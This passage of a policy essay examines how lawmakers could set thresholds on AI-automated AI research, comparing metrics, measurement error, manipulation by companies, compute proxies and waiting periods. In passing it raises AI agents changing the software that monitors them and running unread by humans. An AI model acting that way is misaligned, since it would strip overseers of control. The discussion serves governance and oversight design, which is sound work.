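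The tax test works partly because companies want to pass it and have to prove that they do. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a US appeals court denied a shipbuilder the credit because the company hadn't adequately documented what share of its work was experimentation. An AI company would usually want to stay below a threshold, so poor records would help it unless the law required it to prove that it was below. Tax authorities can also recover money years later, but deleting a model wouldn't remove what researchers had learned while building it.

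### Six premises

The case for a legal threshold on automated AI research needs six premises:

1. The definition is clear enough that two competent auditors would get about the same number.
2. The baseline stays the same from year to year.
3. Auditors know how large the error is, and it is small enough for the purpose.
4. Companies can't cheaply change the number without changing how they do research.
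5. The number arrives early enough to act on.
6. The number rises when the harm or risk that the law is meant to prevent rises.

If all six hold, a legislature can choose a line and attach duties to it. How well they need to hold depends on the duties, since a wrongly required report does far less damage than a wrongly imposed ban. The table compares the four measures with training compute:

| Premise | Critical-path share | Researcher equivalents | Time saved | Progress multiplier | Training compute |
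|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | No | No | Yes, for elapsed time on a stated project | Only with an agreed index of capabilities | Mostly |
| Fixed baseline | Hard to keep | No fixed unit of "one researcher" | Hard to keep | Hard to keep | Not needed |
| Known, small error | Unknown | Unknown | Known only in good trials | Large | Fairly small |
| Hard to manipulate | No | No | No, if staff estimate it | Partly | Mostly |
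| Early enough | After projects finish | Yes | Yes for surveys, later for trials | Up to a year late | Before training |
| Tracks the harm | Poorly | Poorly | Partly | Well for speed, poorly for oversight | Poorly |

A legislature could fix some of the problems with definitions by drafting more carefully. If a law applied when AI made research "twice as fast", the example project would meet the threshold when measured by labour (2.4 times) but not by elapsed time (1.38 times). The law could specify elapsed time, but it would also have to specify the project, because the enlarged version with five training methods has a speedup of 2.5.

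The critical-path share is unsuitable as a legal threshold, however well the law is drafted. When agents improve, the handed-over share doesn't change and the AI-time share falls. A company could therefore comply with a legal limit on the AI-time share by buying faster agents, which would defeat the limit's purpose.

Baselines are a problem for all four measures. A baseline set at a date such as 2024 never changes, but nobody can go back and time more projects in 2024. A regulator could have companies keep an old model and its tools, then time some work with them every year. This would work for a few years, until researchers had forgotten how to work with such a weak model or their projects had become too difficult for it.

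Of these measures, the progress multiplier is the most directly related to the concern that AI will advance too fast for people to test it. But it can take a year to distinguish a doubled pace from the effect of one unusually good model, and if the pace has doubled, the company will have made two years of progress at the old rate by then. Surveys and trials give results sooner, but what they measure is less directly related to that concern.

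None of the four measures would show how well AI research is overseen, which also affects how much harm it could do. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company whose progress is 1.3 times as fast, but where nobody reads what its agents do, could be more dangerous than one whose progress is twice as fast and whose safety research has kept up.

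Finally, a threshold could cover what AI can do or what it actually does. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two because companies might still employ people to do research that AI could do equally well at the same cost. A limit on actual use would miss a company that has a capable model it isn't using but could start using within days. OpenAI's Critical level avoids this problem by covering both.

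### How companies could shift the numbers

The easiest figure to manipulate is the estimate of how long work would have taken without AI. In the example project, suppose the team estimates that coding by hand would take four days instead of six. The estimated length of the project without AI then falls from 18 days to 16, the time saved from five days to three, and the speedup from 1.38 to 1.23. Four days is a plausible estimate, so a regulator would find it very hard to show that it was dishonest.

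Critical-path shares depend on the company's own records and on how it classifies the time agents spend waiting for people. A company can change its researcher-equivalent figure by comparing its agents with senior researchers instead of interns, or by changing its assumption about how much an extra researcher contributes. Changing that assumption alone can move the result from 100 extra researchers to 1,500.

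A progress multiplier is harder to manipulate if it is calculated from the capabilities of released models. A company could hold back its best model, but it would lose sales. It has more freedom in choosing the method. Anthropic's result for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date chosen for the start of the new trend. A law would have to fix that date, the benchmarks and the treatment of unreleased models before anyone knew the results.

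If a high average would stop a company's research, employees who own shares in it have a reason to give low answers, which could bias the results even if nobody lies. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may also understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Outside evaluators could reduce the bias by choosing which projects to examine and timing some of them. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, which is roughly what this would require.

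### How often a rule would be wrong

A simple calculation, with made-up numbers, shows what measurement error would do to a legal threshold. Suppose a rule applies when a company's estimated progress multiplier is above 2. The company's true multiplier is 1.6, and the logarithm of the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard error *s*. The chance that the rule applies by mistake is

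*1 − Φ(ln(2/1.6) / s)*

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If *s* is 0.25, about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 1.28 of the truth, and the rule applies wrongly 19% of the time. If *s* is 0.5, it does so 33% of the time. A company with a true multiplier of 2.5 escapes the rule equally often, because 2.5 is as far above 2 as 1.6 is below it on a logarithmic scale.

The critique of OpenAI's red line offers some evidence on the real error. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long the efficiency of pre-training, the main stage of training, takes to double, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This implies a log standard error of about 0.3 for the rate of algorithmic progress. A multiplier compares two rates, so if both had this error independently, the multiplier's log standard error would be 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. It would be smaller if the same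 mistakes affected both rates and partly cancelled out, but larger if auditors also had to separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and chips.

| Log standard error | A true 1.6 triggers the rule | A true 2.5 escapes it | Wrong triggers, if nine companies in ten are at 1.6 and one is at 2.5 | Estimates that leave real doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 19% | 67% | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| 0.42 | 30% | 30% | 79% | 1.0 to 4.0 |
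| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 81% | 0.9 to 4.6 |

The fourth column shows the effect of a 19% error rate. If a large majority of companies are below the line, most of those that trigger the rule will do so by mistake, even though it classifies about four in five companies correctly. The last column gives the estimates for which a regulator couldn't be 95% confident which side of the line the true value was on.

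Measuring more often helps only if the rule combines the measurements. If the error is 0.25 and each quarterly estimate has an independent error, a company at 1.6 has a 56% chance of triggering the rule at least once in a year. If the rule uses the geometric average of the four estimates instead, the chance falls to about 4%. But averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. In the example project, using labour instead of elapsed time multiplies the measured speedup by 1.75 in every measurement.

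With an error of 0.42, a company with a true multiplier of 1.6 would have less than a 1% chance of an estimate above 5, so the critique seems too pessimistic in suggesting that even a fivefold acceleration might be within the measurement error. A threshold of 5 would be good at excluding companies with little or no acceleration, but a company with a true multiplier of 4 would cross it by mistake 30% of the time. Companies would also reach it later than a lower threshold, and lateness was the critique's main complaint.

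### Why courts can use counterfactual estimates

Courts regularly rely on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. In price-fixing cases, economists estimate what customers would have paid without the cartel. The US Supreme Court held in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946) that a jury may make a reasonable estimate of damages when the wrongdoer's actions have made an exact figure impossible. In merger cases, judges compare likely prices with and without the merger. It would be strange to reject an estimate of AI's effect on research just because nobody can observe the world without AI.

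This is a good argument for allowing such estimates as evidence, but a much weaker one for automatic thresholds, because courts examine one case at a time. Each side has experts who criticise the other's assumptions, often for months, and the judge can choose a method that suits the facts. In a damages case, the court has also already found that the company broke the law, so an error in the estimate changes how much it pays, whereas with an automatic threshold the same error could decide whether the company has broken the law.

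US merger law shows how to combine easily counted quantities with counterfactual estimates. The quantities determine which deals get attention, and the estimates come in later, when people have time to argue about them. Companies have to notify the government of deals above a certain dollar value and then usually wait 30 days before completing them. The 2023 merger guidelines also presume that a merger is harmful if it raises a standard index of market concentration far enough, though the companies can dispute this with evidence about the particular market.

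### Reviews, ranges and several measures

Lawmakers could use the same approach for AI research by making the threshold trigger a review instead of a ban. If nine companies in ten are at 1.6, most reviews will still be unnecessary, but an unnecessary review would only take up some weeks of auditors' and researchers' time. Auditors could use that time to examine critical paths, run a small trial and read the agents' logs.

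A safety review can be required before a model enters a new stage of use, so it doesn't need a numerical trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and again before public release. Every company has stages like these, and checking whether a model has reached one is easier than measuring how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI runs these reviews itself, but a law could assign them to outsiders.

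A regulator could also replace the single threshold with a range. With an error of 0.25, estimates below 1.3 could lead to no action, those above 3.0 to strict duties, and those in between to further investigation. With an error of 0.5, the middle range would extend from 0.9 to 4.6. Even a company whose AI had no effect on its progress would fall in that range more often than not, so the estimates would be little help in deciding which companies to investigate.

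Legislators also have to decide whether the government or the company has the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 2, the error is 0.25, and the required confidence is 95%. The government would fail to prove that a company at 2.5 is above the threshold 77% of the time, and a company at 1.6 would fail just as often if it had to prove that it is below.

OpenAI took the stricter approach with its Astra model. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September after more tests. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard when further tests can settle the question in a few weeks. For the progress multiplier, better evidence may take a year, and a company could be restricted unnecessarily for that whole time.

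Combining several measures can reduce the errors. Suppose three measures are each wrong 19% of the time, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires two of the three to be above their lines is wrong only 9% of the time. A rule that applies when any one of them is above its line would mistakenly catch a company at 1.6 in 46% of cases. In practice, the errors would overlap, since a survey of time saved and an estimate of researcher equivalents may both rely on the same people's guesses.

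Chan and colleagues also recommend using metrics in combination because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. They give the example of AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work become more common. Either change alone might be harmless, but both together would give a regulator good reason to investigate. Measuring them doesn't require estimating what would have happened without AI.

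### Proxies that a regulator could count

Regulators could also use a proxy for AI's effect, such as the share of research compute used for inference, which should rise as agents do more of the work. Chan and colleagues think data on how companies divide their compute would be relatively easy to collect and well suited to confidential reports to governments. Confidentiality would matter because companies regard this information as commercially sensitive.

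A fixed limit on the share could become outdated very quickly. At the rate OpenAI reported for its coding agents, a hundredfold rise in six months, the share could grow from 2% to 20% between quarterly reports to the regulator.

A company could also manipulate the share. If 20 of its 100 units of research compute go to inference, adding 100 units for experiments halves the share to 10% without reducing automation. The company could also run its research agents through its commercial service and record them as ordinary customer use. More efficient models would lower the share even if they did the same work.

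A careless definition could discourage safety measures. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. If the monitors are AI models, watching agents more closely uses more inference, and counting that inference towards the limit would penalise companies for supervising their agents. The rule would therefore have to exclude monitoring, and auditors would have to check that companies didn't label other work as monitoring.

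Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to compute. This share can be calculated from ordinary accounts, but it rises whenever a company buys more chips. A company that spends $1 on salaries for every $2 on compute has a compute share of 67%. If it doubles its compute spending to run larger experiments, the share rises to 80% even if AI does none of the research.

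AI permission lists, as Chan and colleagues call them, may be a more useful record for oversight. They set out which actions AI systems may take with different levels of human approval, or none. A law could require a person's approval before an agent launches a large training run or changes the software that monitors it. An auditor can check a permission without estimating a counterfactual. But people can approve requests without reading them, so the auditor would also have to test whether reviewers notice planted errors.

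OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes thresholds based on perplexity and other capability tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate for a given model and text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. And since perplexity measures capability, it wouldn't show how much research AI was doing or how well people were supervising it.

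The critique of OpenAI's red line proposes a simpler rule, which is to halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. Two months is meant to be roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts. This threshold is clearer than "superhuman research scientist", but two months of working time is about 330 hours, around 20 times the longest horizon METR's current tasks can reliably measure. It also matters whether the two months are working time or calendar time. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, models would reach two months of working time in about 15 months and two months of calendar hours in about 23.

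Amodei's waiting period would directly limit the speed of the feedback. If a company had to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model before using it to build successors, it could complete at most four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, even if training took no time. A regulator would need only the dates and the agents' logs to check compliance. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom.

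The wait wouldn't stop older models from speeding up research, so progress could still accelerate between rounds. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. A company that trains one model continuously and updates it every week could claim that it never finishes training, or that each update is too small to count. The law would have to set how large an improvement in capability restarts the wait, but evaluators could measure that improvement by testing the models, and nobody would have to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.
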